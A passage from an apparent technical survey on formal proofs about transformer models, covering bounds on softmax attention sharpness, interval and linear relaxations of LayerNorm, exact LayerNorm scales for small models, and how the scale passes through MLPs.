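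of the attention. It follows that changing one input token, other than the last, can change the final output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. As a result, a transformer with fixed weights cannot keep a constant margin on a task where a single distant token decides the answer.

Hahn stresses that this describes the limit of very long inputs. With $A = 10$, the bound on a single weight falls below 1 only at about 485 million tokens. A compact proof usually covers inputs of a fixed length, so the size of the gap matters more than behavior in the limit.

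Measurements on trained models suggest that the problem is nevertheless a practical one. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest score. Replacing $\gamma$ by $\delta$ in the basic bound gives an upper limit on the top weight:

$$w_* \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\delta}}.$$

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, by Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), reports the spread $\delta$ for attention heads in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open language models from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. The average over all heads was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one, and the highest values were 14.78 and 32.74. Over 4,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. Putting 99% on one token requires a spread of at least 12.9, which only a small share of the heads in Gemma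 2B can reach. These numbers come from one document and two older models, and a smaller spread is enough at early positions in the text, where there are fewer tokens to attend to.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of at most 16. The head focused sharply on the largest item in sets of that size. When they repeatedly doubled the set size, the head's attention spread out and approached a uniform average. Accuracy on short inputs is therefore poor evidence that the score gap is large enough for long ones.

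*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) proposes multiplying the scores by $\log n$. With a score gap of $\gamma$, the basic bound then limits each competitor's weight relative to the top to $n^{-\gamma}$ instead of $e^{-\gamma}$. A gap of 1 keeps the top weight above one half at every length, and with a gap of 2 the competitors' total weight shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Without this scaling, the paper's hand-built transformers can still be right on every input, but their confidence falls towards that of a random guess as the input gets longer. Their accuracy could still be proved, but the margin for errors in the proof's bounds would shrink too.

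### Which trained heads suit the method

A limited literature search found no compact proof or verified circuit that replaces a trained model's attention with a hard choice, for induction heads or any other task, so this section has no published gaps or accuracy bounds to report. The closest result is the sub-cubic proof by Gross and colleagues. Like the basic bound, it derives its smallest attention weight from the maximum's lead, but it keeps that weight in the formula instead of setting it to 1 and adding an error term.

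Theoretical work on induction heads contains bounds of this type. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) constructs a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that approximates an induction head, and the quality of the approximation does not depend on sequence length. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) studies how training produces such heads. One of its error terms depends on how far the first layer's attention weights fall short of 1. The bound multiplies this shortfall by $12(1 + a/\varepsilon)$, where $a$ is the second layer's score for a full match and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps denominators away from zero. With $a = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 1,212. Such a bound is useful for studying limits but is probably too loose to certify a particular model.

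A proof for a trained induction head would need a score gap in each of the two layers, and the gap in the second layer would have to stay large enough after the first layer's error changes the scores there.

Repeated tokens are a further complication. The *Cookbook* gives the example ACABDACDCA, in which the three As before the final one are followed by C, B and C. If the second layer attends equally to all three matches, C gets two thirds of the attention and the model predicts C. If B and C had followed equally often, the prediction would depend on small differences between the scores. A proof could avoid this by certifying only the sequences in which one continuation is clearly the most common.

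The method suits heads that copy or look up one item, provided the gap comfortably exceeds the logarithm of the number of competitors. A head that always attends to the previous token is a good candidate, because its gap may depend mostly on position rather than on the text. Hahn cites studies finding that trained heads often concentrate on one or a few positions, and that the most important heads clearly do. But those studies describe typical inputs, and a proof depends on the smallest gap over all the inputs it certifies.

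It is also possible to rule some heads out from their weights alone. Veličković and colleagues prove that the spread $\delta$ is at most

$$2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i\|x_i\|,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, $y$ is the vector that produces the query, and the $x_i$ are the vectors that produce the keys. (If the model divides its scores by $\sqrt d$, the limit shrinks by the same factor.) If this number is below $\log(n-1)$, no position can ever get more than half of the attention.

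Even when a head is fairly sharp, a proof still needs the error term, because replacing softmax with hard attention gives a different function. Veličković and colleagues point out that setting the temperature to zero can lower accuracy, because a trained head sometimes gives a wrong item the highest score. In that case, softmax would still give the right item some of the attention.

The hard-choice approximation doesn't work for heads that average over many tokens, for example to estimate how often something occurs in a text, because their output depends on all the tokens together and no single value comes close to it. For these heads, a small spread in the scores is useful instead of a large gap. If the scores of the $n$ tokens differ by at most $\delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so the head is close to a plain average when $\delta$ is small. If $\delta$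 is 0.1, replacing the head's output with the plain average of the values causes an error of at most about 5% of the difference between the largest and smallest values.

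## What interval and linear bounds lose on LayerNorm

Like softmax, LayerNorm divides by a quantity that depends on the input. This quantity is computed from the variance, and when the variance is zero, only the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the division finite. A relaxation that bounds the variance too loosely can give output bounds hundreds of times too wide, even when no vector that can actually occur has a small variance.

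### From centring to division

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, squares the centred coordinates, averages the squares, takes the square root of the average plus $\varepsilon$, and divides the centred coordinates by the result. Subtracting the mean and averaging are linear, so a linear relaxation represents them exactly. For the other steps, Shi and colleagues use chords and tangents, as they do for softmax. The square is convex, like the exponential, but the square root is concave, so its chord gives a lower bound and its tangents give upper bounds. Division is harder to bound directly because $x/y$ curves in $y$, and the point where it comes closest to a bounding plane may not be a corner of the range. They bound the reciprocal first and then multiply, using the same planes as for attention scores.

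A vector with two coordinates is enough to show the losses. Let $x_1$ lie in $[1, 3]$ and $x_2$ in $[-3, -1]$, and ignore $\varepsilon$, the gain and the bias. The centred vector is $(c, -c)$ with $c = (x_1 - x_2)/2$. Its standard deviation is also $c$, because $c$ is positive, so the output is always $(1, -1)$. (In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues suggest $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ as codes for false and true because LayerNorm preserves them.)

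Interval arithmetic starts with the mean, which lies in $[-1, 1]$. Subtracting it from $x_1$ gives $[0, 4]$. The variance then lies in $[0, 16]$ and the standard deviation in $[0, 4]$. Dividing $[0, 4]$ by $[0, 4]$ can give any non-negative number. Adding $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common default, to the variance limits the result to about 1,265.

Most of this loss comes from treating $x_1$ and the mean as independent, although the mean includes the term $x_1/2$. Simplifying $x_1 - \mu$ to $(x_1 - x_2)/2$ before taking ranges puts both the centred coordinate and the standard deviation in $[1, 3]$, so their quotient lies in $[1/3, 3]$.

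The remaining error comes from the division. A quotient of 3 would need a numerator of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, but here the two are always equal. In general, a large centred coordinate makes the variance large too. One can keep part of this dependency by separating the coordinate from the rest of the variance. If $c_k$ is positive and $R = \frac1d\sum_{j\ne k} c_j^2$, then

$$\frac{c_k}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac1d + \frac{R+\varepsilon}{c_k^2}}}.$$

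The right side rises with $c_k$ and falls as $R$ rises, so its extremes are easy to find. In the example, the resulting interval is about $[0.447, 1.342]$. This interval is still not exact, because the bound allows the two centred coordinates to have different sizes.

### When the variance bound reaches zero

Shi and colleagues attribute the looseness of their bounds to the squaring step in the variance. If the range of a centred coordinate includes zero, their linear lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens for many coordinates, the lower bound on the variance becomes small. When it happens for all of them, the lower bound on the variance is zero, and the upper bound on the LayerNorm scale rises to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about 316 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$.

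The linear bound can reach zero even if no range includes zero. In the two-coordinate example, the variance is $c^2$ with $c$ in $[1, 3]$. Shi and colleagues prefer to place the tangent at the midpoint, which gives $4c - 4$. This is zero at $c = 1$, where the true variance is 1, so the linear method does worse than intervals here. Two changes each avoid the problem: placing the tangent at $c = 1$, which gives $2c - 1$, or keeping the interval bound alongside the linear one.

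The four-coordinate vector $(1, 2, 3, 6)$ has a variance of 3.5. If each coordinate can vary by 2 in either direction, all four centred ranges include zero, so bounding them separately allows a scale of 316. The smallest possible variance is 0.125, which gives a scale of about 2.8. The separate bounds are too loose because they allow the mean to take a different value for each coordinate.

For coordinates with independent ranges $[l_i, u_i]$, a proof can compute the smallest variance exactly. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from the coordinates to any single number $t$, so

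$$v_{\min} = \min_t\; \frac1d \sum_i \mathrm{dist}(t, [l_i, u_i])^2,$$

where the distance is zero if $t$ lies inside the range. This is a convex function of one variable. In the four-coordinate example the best $t$ is 3.5.

Using the exact minimum of the variance helps more in wide vectors, where simplifying $x_i - \mu$ no longer helps much. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, the width of GPT-2 Small. Their values look like draws from a standard normal distribution, and each is uncertain by 1. The mean can then also move by 1, so each centred coordinate is uncertain by almost 2. Separate bounds on the squares allow a scale of up to about 9.3, while the exact minimum of the variance limits it to about 2.6. If the uncertainty is 1.5, separate bounds allow a scale of up to about 49.

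Even the exact minimum doesn't solve the whole problem. If the coordinates of $(1, 2, 3, 6)$ are uncertain by 2.5, the set includes $(3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5)$. The variance there really is zero and the scale really is 316, but the output is zero because every centred coordinate is zero. A bound that multiplies the largest scale by the largest centred coordinate combines two extremes that never occur together. (If the LayerNorm receives only a finite list of vectors, a proof can avoid all this by computing each scale exactly.)

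### How much the variance cost in 2020

Shi and colleagues removed the variance from LayerNorm in their main experiments. To measure the effect of this change, they also trained models with standard LayerNorm and models with no LayerNorm. The table gives their results, averaged over ten sentences, for changes to one word's vector measured by Euclidean distance. The last column is the certified radius divided by the distance to the closest word that changes the answer.

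| Dataset | Layers | LayerNorm | Accuracy | Certified radius | Closest harmful word | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.384 | 0.13% |
| Yelp | 1 | Centring only | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 1 | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.905 | 49% |
| Yelp | 2 | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.507 | 0.016% |
| Yelp | 2 | Centring only | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
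| Yelp | 2 | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.042 | 15% |
| SST | 1 | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.630 | 0.08% |
| SST | 1 | Centring only | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 1 | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.628 | 71% |
| SST | 2 | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.649 | 0.017% |
| SST | 2 | Centring only | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 2 | None | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.610 | 50% |

Centring alone makes almost no difference to the certified share, as expected of a linear step. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the share by a factor of several hundred or more. The radii understate this loss because the closest harmful word is about 15 times further away in the standard Yelp models. The greater distance probably arises because their word vectors are larger, and LayerNorm right after the embedding removes most of the effect of that size.

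Changing the model instead of improving the bound barely affected accuracy in these small classifiers. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) also modifies LayerNorm to avoid dividing by a small variance.

### The normalized vector as a point on a sphere

The output of LayerNorm has a nearly fixed length, whatever the input. Let $z$ be the output before the gain and bias. Its coordinates sum to zero, and *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) gives its exact squared length as

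$$\|z\|^2 = \frac{d\,v}{v+\varepsilon}.$$

If the variance is at least 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the length of $z$ is within 0.05% of $\sqrt d$, so the possible outputs lie almost exactly on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. A variance near zero can make $z$ shorter, but its length never exceeds $\sqrt d$.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on each coordinate from these two facts. The other $d-1$ coordinates must sum to $-z_k$, so their squares sum to at least $z_k^2/(d-1)$. Adding $z_k^2$ cannot bring the total above $d$, which gives

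$$|z_k| \le \sqrt{d-1}.$$

In the two-coordinate example, this lowers the upper bound on the first output from 1.342 to 1, the exact value. At width 768 the limit is about 27.7, but a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. The limit is therefore loose for most coordinates, though much better than no bound.

A proof loses more if it keeps only these limits and forgets the sphere, because very few coordinates can be near their limits at once. Later layers mostly use weighted sums of the coordinates. For a weight vector $a$, let $a'$ be the vector after multiplying each entry by the corresponding gain and subtracting the mean of the results. The sphere then gives

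$$|a \cdot (\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) - \beta)| \;\le\; \sqrt d\,\|a'\|.$$

With a gain of 1 and $a = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, this bound is 4, and $z = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ reaches it. Limiting each of the four coordinates separately to $\pm\sqrt3$ gives a bound of 6.93. At width 768, if the weights are an equal mix of 1s and −1s, the bound from separate limits is almost 28 times as large as the exact one.

The fixed length also helps rule out sharp attention heads. Veličković and colleagues limit the spread of a head's scores in terms of the lengths of the vectors that enter it. After LayerNorm, no such vector can be longer than $\sqrt d\,\max_i|\gamma_i| + \|\beta\|$, so one can compute the limit from the weights alone.

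The sphere also gives tighter bounds when the inputs lie close together. Suppose an input can move by at most $\rho$ in Euclidean distance, and its centred vector has length $N > \rho$. That vector can then turn by at most $\arcsin(\rho/N)$, which is about 15.5 degrees for $(1, 2, 3, 6)$ with $\rho = 1$. The last output coordinate starts at 1.60, and this limit on the angle gives it an upper bound of 1.72. Intervals with exact centring give an upper bound of 3.19.

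Zhang and colleagues use only the coordinate limits, but combine them with another relaxation that keeps track of dependencies. They describe a set of vectors by polynomials in shared factors that range from −1 to 1, so terms with the same factor can cancel. For LayerNorm they start from the derivative at the centre of the set. Without $\varepsilon$ and the gain, it is

$$J = \frac1\sigma\left(I - \frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top - \frac1d zz^\top\right),$$

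where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The two subtracted terms remove changes that shift all coordinates equally or rescale the centred vector, since LayerNorm ignores both. In the two-coordinate example no other kind of change exists, so $J$ is zero and the linear approximation is exact.

For larger vectors, the proof has to add a bound on the error of this approximation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the error grows with the square of the distance from the centre and with $1/\sigma^3$. The second factor should probably be $1/\sigma^2$, because multiplying the input and its perturbation by the same number doesn't change the output. With either factor, a sound bound has to allow for the smallest $\sigma$ in the set, so a lower bound on the variance that is near zero is again a problem.

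Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the coordinate limits on a two-layer transformer with a width of 8 and 1,218 parameters. The table gives the width of the output bounds, averaged over three inputs, for perturbations of each input coordinate from 0.01 to 0.1. The softmax constraint requires attention weights to sum to one.

| Method | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 63.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
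| Polynomials, no constraints | 1.10 | 11.5 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| With LayerNorm limits | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| With softmax constraint | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 656 |
| With both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The LayerNorm limits change nothing at the smallest perturbation and make the bound about 540 times narrower at the largest. But the width then hardly depends on the size of the perturbation, which suggests that the limits determine it. Such a bound would hold for almost any input, so it contains little information about the particular input set. The table has no row for intervals with the LayerNorm limits, although these limits don't require polynomials and would probably have prevented most of the growth there too. At a perturbation of 0.02, adding the LayerNorm limits to the softmax constraint made the bound looser. A verifier could avoid this by computing both bounds and keeping the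 tighter one.

The method also gives useful bounds on a pretrained model when the perturbations are very small. GPT-2 Small applies LayerNorm before its first attention layer. With every input coordinate perturbed by up to 0.001, Zhang and colleagues certify in 70.2% of cases that a head's most attended position in that layer stays the same. Interval bounds certify 52.3% and CROWN 43.5%, while a search for counterexamples shows that no sound method could exceed 72.7%. In the second layer, Zhang and colleagues certify 47.9% of cases, and the upper limit is 78.1%. Their second-layer certificates rely on an approximation error estimated from samples, so they are not proofs in the sense used here. In a related test of GPT-2's final output, an attack overturned two cases certified using the sampled estimate with a safety factor of 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2.

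### Is RMSNorm easier?

RMSNorm skips the centring, so it avoids the first source of error in interval arithmetic. On the two-coordinate example, plain intervals give $[1/3, 3]$. The formula that separates $c_k$ from $R$ also works for RMSNorm, with the raw coordinates in place of the centred ones. When the input coordinates vary independently, the formula's extremes are attained, so it gives the exact range of each output coordinate. In the example, that range is about $[0.447, 1.342]$.

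The advantage is smaller for a linear verifier, which already handles centring exactly. RMSNorm's denominator can also approach zero, but only when all the coordinates are near zero, not just nearly equal. For any vector, the mean square is the variance plus the square of the mean, so it is never smaller than the variance.

RMSNorm's worst-case sensitivity is just as high, however. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, proves that RMSNorm magnifies the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$. With a gain of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, this bound is again about 316, and RMSNorm approaches it as both inputs approach zero. If the mean square is at least $m$ throughout a convex set of inputs, the bound drops to $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{m+\varepsilon}$ on that set.

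The length limit for RMSNorm is almost the same too. *MXNorm* (2026), which proposes a form of normalization that needs less computation on low-precision hardware, proves that no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt d$ before the gain. At width 768 this is 27.71, compared with 27.69 for LayerNorm. None of the experiments described above tests RMSNorm, so they don't show how much easier it is to bound in a trained model.

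## Exact LayerNorm scales from a finite list of tokens and positions

Bounds on LayerNorm are loose because they have to allow for every vector in a continuous set. The first LayerNorm of a small transformer receives far fewer vectors. Take a model like the Max-of-4 models, but with LayerNorm before its attention head. The input to that LayerNorm is always one token embedding plus one position embedding. With 64 tokens and 4 positions there are only 256 such vectors, so a proof can compute the scale of each one exactly. After attention, the list of possible vectors becomes too long for this, but each vector is still a weighted average of known ones, which is enough for useful bounds. (The derivations below that name no source are original, though most are elementary.)

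### A table of effective embeddings

The linear parts of LayerNorm can move into the weights. To take care of the centring, subtract from each embedding the mean of its own coordinates. Let $\bar E_t$ and $\bar P_i$ be the centred embeddings of token $t$ and position $i$. The scale is then

$$r_{t,i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac1d\|\bar E_t + \bar P_i\|^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

The query, key and value projections absorb the LayerNorm gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$, and its bias $b$ becomes $\beta W + b$. The attention head then takes its input, the effective embedding $r_{t,i}(\bar E_t + \bar P_i)$, from a table with 256 rows.

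The bias $\beta$ changes the attention weights only through the query, and the table of scores includes this effect. In the keys, $\beta$ adds the same number to every score for a given query, which leaves the softmax unchanged. In the values, it adds the same vector at every position, and since the weights sum to one, the head's output shifts by exactly that vector.

The direct path still uses the raw embeddings, because the residual connection bypasses the LayerNorm. In models that also normalize right after the embedding, the direct path starts from normalized vectors too. According to Shi and colleagues, the original transformers do this.

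The model predicts from the last position, so the query has 64 possible values and the table needs $64 \times 256 = 16{,}384$ scores. Without LayerNorm, it needs only $64 \times 64$ token scores and $64 \times 4$ position scores, or 4,352 in total. The OV circuit's table grows by the same amount. At width 32, computing all the scores takes about a million operations, while the whole cubic proof takes about 34 million. Only 12,352 of the scores can occur, because the key at the last position always holds the same token as the query. For Max-of-20, the full table has 81,920 scores, compared with 5,376 without LayerNorm.

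Computing the scales is feasible even for a real language model. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, or about 51 million combinations. Expanding the squared length gives

$$\|\bar E_t + \bar P_i\|^2 = \|\bar E_t\|^2 + \|\bar P_i\|^2 + 2\,\bar E_t\cdot\bar P_i,$$

so the main work is one inner product per combination, or about $4 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications in total. A table with a score for every pair of these vectors is another matter, since it would have more than $10^{15}$ entries per head. Many recent models add no position embedding at all and instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Their first normalization then needs only one scale per token.

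Expressivity theory uses a similar idea. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) points out that if each number is stored in a fixed number of bits, a finite lookup table can implement any operation on a single position, including LayerNorm, and a transformer's MLPs can store the table. This is enough for a theorem about what transformers can compute in principle, but a table covering every vector of 32 16-bit numbers would have $2^{512}$ entries, too many to write down. The table for the first LayerNorm is manageable because there are few tokens and positions.

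### Scores that no longer add

In the Max-of-K models, each score is the sum of a token part and a position part. LayerNorm multiplies this sum by a scale that depends on both. For a fixed last token, and up to a constant that softmax ignores, the score becomes

$$s(t,i) = r_{t,i}\,\big(a(t) + b(i)\big),$$

where $a(t)$ and $b(i)$ are the two parts before scaling.

For example, let the centred embeddings be $(3,-3,0,0)$ for token A and $(0,0,3,-3)$ for token B. Let the positions add $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$, and let the query be $(1,-1,1,-1)$. If we ignore $\varepsilon$ and do not divide by $\sqrt d$, the scores are as follows.

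| Token and position | Vector | Score before scaling | Variance | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, position 1 | (4, −4, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 2.83 |
| A, position 2 | (3, −3, 1, −1) | 8 | 5 | 3.58 |
| B, position 1 | (1, −1, 3, −3) | 8 | 5 | 3.58 |
| B, position 2 | (0, 0, 4, −4) | 8 | 8 | 2.83 |

Before scaling, attention doesn't depend on the token or the position. After scaling, A gets more attention at position 2 and B gets more at position 1, which no sum of a token part and a position part can produce.

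This breaks the argument that lets the cubic proof check only pure sequences. Lemma 8 of Gross and colleagues compares a sequence with different tokens at two positions to the two sequences that repeat one of those tokens at both positions. It shows that the mixed sequence always falls between the other two, so it can't be the worst case. Its proof splits each exponential into a token factor and a position factor, which requires additive scores.

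Suppose a third position holds the maximum, which has a score of 4.1 and contributes −1 to a logit difference, while A and B each contribute +1. The logit difference is about −0.07 with either two copies of A or two copies of B, so the model is right in both cases. But with B at position 1 and A at position 2, the difference is about +0.09, and the model is wrong.

One repair adds a correction term to an additive approximation of the scores. Suppose that, for a given last token, every score in the table lies within $R$ of some additive formula $a'(t) + b'(i)$. For a fixed wrong output, call a token harmful if its contribution to the logit difference, including the direct path, is positive. The proof can replace the true scores with the additive ones, raised by $R$ for harmful tokens and lowered by $R$ for the others. This can only increase each term in the sum that decides the sign of the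 logit difference. Because the shift depends on the token and not on the position, the new scores are still additive, so the worst sequence is pure. The OV circuit also depends on both token and position, but the proof can use each token's most harmful value over all positions.

In the example, the best additive formula gives every entry a score of 3.20, and $R$ is about 0.37. The correction raises both lower tokens to 3.58 everywhere, and the proof rejects the group. The rejection is correct because one of the mixed sequences fails.

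The size of the correction depends on how strongly position affects the scale. Suppose scores rise from −39 to 39 with token size, and moving a token to another position changes its scale by up to 1%. This spread of scores is about the same as in the Max-of-4 models. Then $R$ is about 0.2 for the whole table, but about 0.03 for tokens within ten steps of each other. Tokens far below the maximum get almost no attention, so a proof could fit the additive formula to the tokens near the maximum and use a looser bound for the rest.

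The other repair is to use the earlier test that adds up the most harmful term at each position, since it works for any table of scores by token and position. In the example, the test picks B at position 1 and A at position 2, which finds the failing sequence directly. The worst token may now differ between positions, so the first LayerNorm makes this proof longer, without loosening the bound. For Max-of-4, the 5.5 million combinations of last token, maximum, lower token and wrong output become about 16.5 million terms, because each combination needs one term for each of up to three free positions.

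The sub-cubic proof also needs a repair, because its rule for the worst order of two kinds of token separates the token and position parts of the score too.

### The last LayerNorm before the logits

A LayerNorm after attention receives the head's output added to the residual stream. Listing its inputs would mean listing all 16.8 million sequences, which is brute force. But the inputs have a simple form. Let $x$ be the residual vector at the last position and $u_i$ the vector that the head would add if it attended only to position $i$. The weights sum to one, so

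$$h = x + \sum_i w_i u_i = \sum_i w_i p_i, \qquad p_i = x + u_i.$$

Each $p_i$ comes from a known list, and only the attention weights are unknown. The list has one vector for each combination of last token, attended token and position, which gives 16,384 vectors in a Max-of-4 model.

If the next step is to compute the logits, the scale often doesn't matter. Write $\sigma = \sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$, where $v$ is the variance of $h$, so that LayerNorm divides by $\sigma$. The logit difference for a wrong output is then

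$$\Delta = \frac{D}{\sigma} + B.$$

Here $D$ is linear in $h$ and includes the centring and the gain, so $D = \sum_i w_i D_i$ with one known value $D_i$ for each attended vector. $B$ comes from the LayerNorm bias and any bias on the logits. If $B$ is zero for every wrong output, dividing by $\sigma$ cannot change which logit is largest. It is then enough to cancel the softmax denominator as before and check that $\sum_i e^{s_i}D_i$ is negative. RMSNorm usually has no bias, so this will often work for models that use it.

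If $B$ is not zero, the model is right when $D + B\sigma < 0$ for every wrong output, and $\sigma$ matters again. A positive $B$ favours the wrong output, so the proof needs an upper bound on $\sigma$. Up to a constant factor, $\sigma$ is the length of the centred vector with one extra coordinate for $\varepsilon$, and the length of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the lengths. Let $\sigma_i$ be the value of $\sigma$ when the head attends only to position $i$. Then

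$$D + B\sigma \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,(D_i + B\sigma_i).$$

The softmax denominator cancels here too, so it is enough to check that $\sum_i e^{s_i}(D_i + B\sigma_i)$ is negative. The bias changes only the number looked up for each attended vector.

A negative $B$ favours the right output. Ignoring it is always safe, but a proof that wants the benefit needs a lower bound on $\sigma$. Choose any reference vector $h_0$, for example the one that results when the head attends only to the maximum, and let $\sigma_0$ be its value of $\sigma$. With bars for centred vectors, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

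$$\sigma \;\ge\; \frac{\frac1d\,\bar h\cdot\bar h_0 + \varepsilon}{\sigma_0}.$$

The right side is again a weighted average of known numbers, one per attended vector, so the same cancellation works. The two sides are equal when $h = h_0$, so the bound should be nearly tight when the head attends mostly to the maximum.

### How long a weighted average can be

When the scale does not drop out, for example because an MLP follows, the proof needs a range for it. Assume that the vectors $p_i$ are already centred, so that the variance of $h$ is $\|h\|^2/d$. The squared length satisfies the identity

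$$\|h\|^2 = \sum_i w_i\|p_i\|^2 \;-\; \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\|p_i - p_j\|^2.$$

The first sum is at most the largest $\|p_i\|^2$, and the second sum is never negative. The squared length is therefore largest when all the attention goes to the position with the longest vector, so finding the largest possible variance only requires finding the longest vector in the list.

The smallest length is harder to find. The possible values of $h$ form the convex hull of the vectors $p_i$, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and the smallest length is the distance from the origin to this set. An optimizer can find it, and the proof only needs to store one vector $g$ of length 1 and use

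$$\|h\| \;\ge\; g\cdot h = \sum_i w_i\, g\cdot p_i \;\ge\; \min_i\, g\cdot p_i.$$

Every choice of $g$ gives a valid bound. If the origin lies outside the hull, the best choice gives the exact distance. The same $g$ can also be used for a whole group of tokens, which requires one inner product for each token and position.

Suppose the residual vector is $x = (1,1,-1,-1)$ and two positions contribute $u_1 = (2,-2,0,0)$ and $u_2 = (-2,2,0,0)$. Then $p_1 = (3,-1,-1,-1)$ and $p_2 = (-1,3,-1,-1)$. Both have a squared length of 12 and a variance of 3, so the variance of $h$ is at most 3. With equal attention, the two contributions cancel and $h = x$, which has a variance of 1. The variance can't be smaller, because the unit vector $g = \frac12(1,1,-1,-1)$ has an inner product of 2 with both $p_1$ and $p_2$, so $h$ has a length of at least 2 and a variance of at least 1.

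| What the proof knows | Variance | LayerNorm scale |
|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each coordinate | at least 0 | up to 316 |
| $h$ is a weighted average of $p_1$ and $p_2$ | 1 to 3 | 0.577 to 1 |
| Position 1 also gets at least 80% of the attention | 1.72 to 3 | 0.577 to 0.762 |

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the first row shows the same failure as the interval bounds of the previous section. The first two coordinates can each fall to −1, but not both at once. Giving each coordinate its own range allows the impossible vector $(-1,-1,-1,-1)$, whose variance is zero.

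The last row uses a bound on attention, which could come from a score gap. Suppose one position, with vector $p_*$, gets at least a share $w$ of the attention. Then the proof can replace each $p_i$ by $w\,p_* + (1-w)\,p_i$ and use the same two bounds on the new list. In the example, this leaves the line segment from $p_1$ to $(2.2,-0.2,-1,-1)$.

Some bound on the attention weights is needed when the attended vectors can cancel the residual vector completely. If $x$ were zero in the example, equal attention would give the zero vector, and no choice of $g$ would help. With at least 80% of the attention on position 1, however, $h$ would be at least 60% as long as $u_1$.

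### Passing the scale through an MLP

In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues observe that multiplying the input of a ReLU MLP without biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. They conclude that if every layer has this property and the output doesn't depend on scale, LayerNorm has no effect on the result. A proof about such an MLP can compute or bound its output before scaling, then multiply by the scale. The LayerNorm bias $\beta$ must also be zero, since it acts as a bias on the MLP's first matrix.

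With a bias $b$, a unit with input $z$ before scaling computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(rz + b) = r\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(z + \frac{b}{r}\right).$$

The scale $r$ still factors out, but it also remains inside the activation in the effective bias $b/r$, so a range for $r$ gives a range for $b/r$. If that range is narrow, most units' pre-activations keep the same sign throughout it.

The scale can't be factored out of a GELU MLP, even one without biases. Doubling GELU's input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.841 to 1.954. Doubling the input from −1 to −2 moves the output closer to zero, from −0.159 to −0.046. A proof about a GELU MLP therefore has to account for the range of the scale inside the activation function.

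Residual connections limit what a proof can gain from ReLU. When LayerNorm comes just before the MLP (the pre-norm design), the block returns

$$h + r\,\mathrm{MLP}(z),$$

where $z$ is the centred input times the gain. The factor $r$ applies to the MLP's contribution but not to $h$, so it changes the balance between them and cannot be dropped. But $r$ is a single number, and the sum is linear in it. If $h$ contributes at most $D_h$ to a logit difference and the MLP contributes at most $D_M$ before scaling, it is enough to check $D_h + rD_M$ at the two ends of the range for $r$. With $D_h = -3$ and $D_M = 3.5$, a scale of up to 1 allows a logit difference of +0.5, and the proof fails. With the limit of 0.762 from the table, the logit difference is at most −0.33 and the proof succeeds.

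The original post-norm design is more convenient in this respect. The LayerNorm comes before the point where the residual connection branches off, so both branches receive the same scaled vector. A bias-free ReLU block then gives

$$rz + \mathrm{MLP}(rz) = r\,\big(z + \mathrm{MLP}(z)\big).$$

If the model computes the logits next, even after another LayerNorm without a bias, the factor $r$ doesn't affect which logit is largest. If another attention layer comes first, $r$ can't be factored out, because each position has its own scale and multiplying queries and keys by these scales changes the gaps between attention scores.

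People who choose the weights by hand can avoid most of these problems. The *Cookbook* suggests storing each number with its negative, which makes the mean zero, so a LayerNorm without a bias can only rescale the vector. If the vector contains only truth values, coded as $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the scale is the same for every input. Ordinary training does not push a network towards such a code.

### Published proofs that keep LayerNorm

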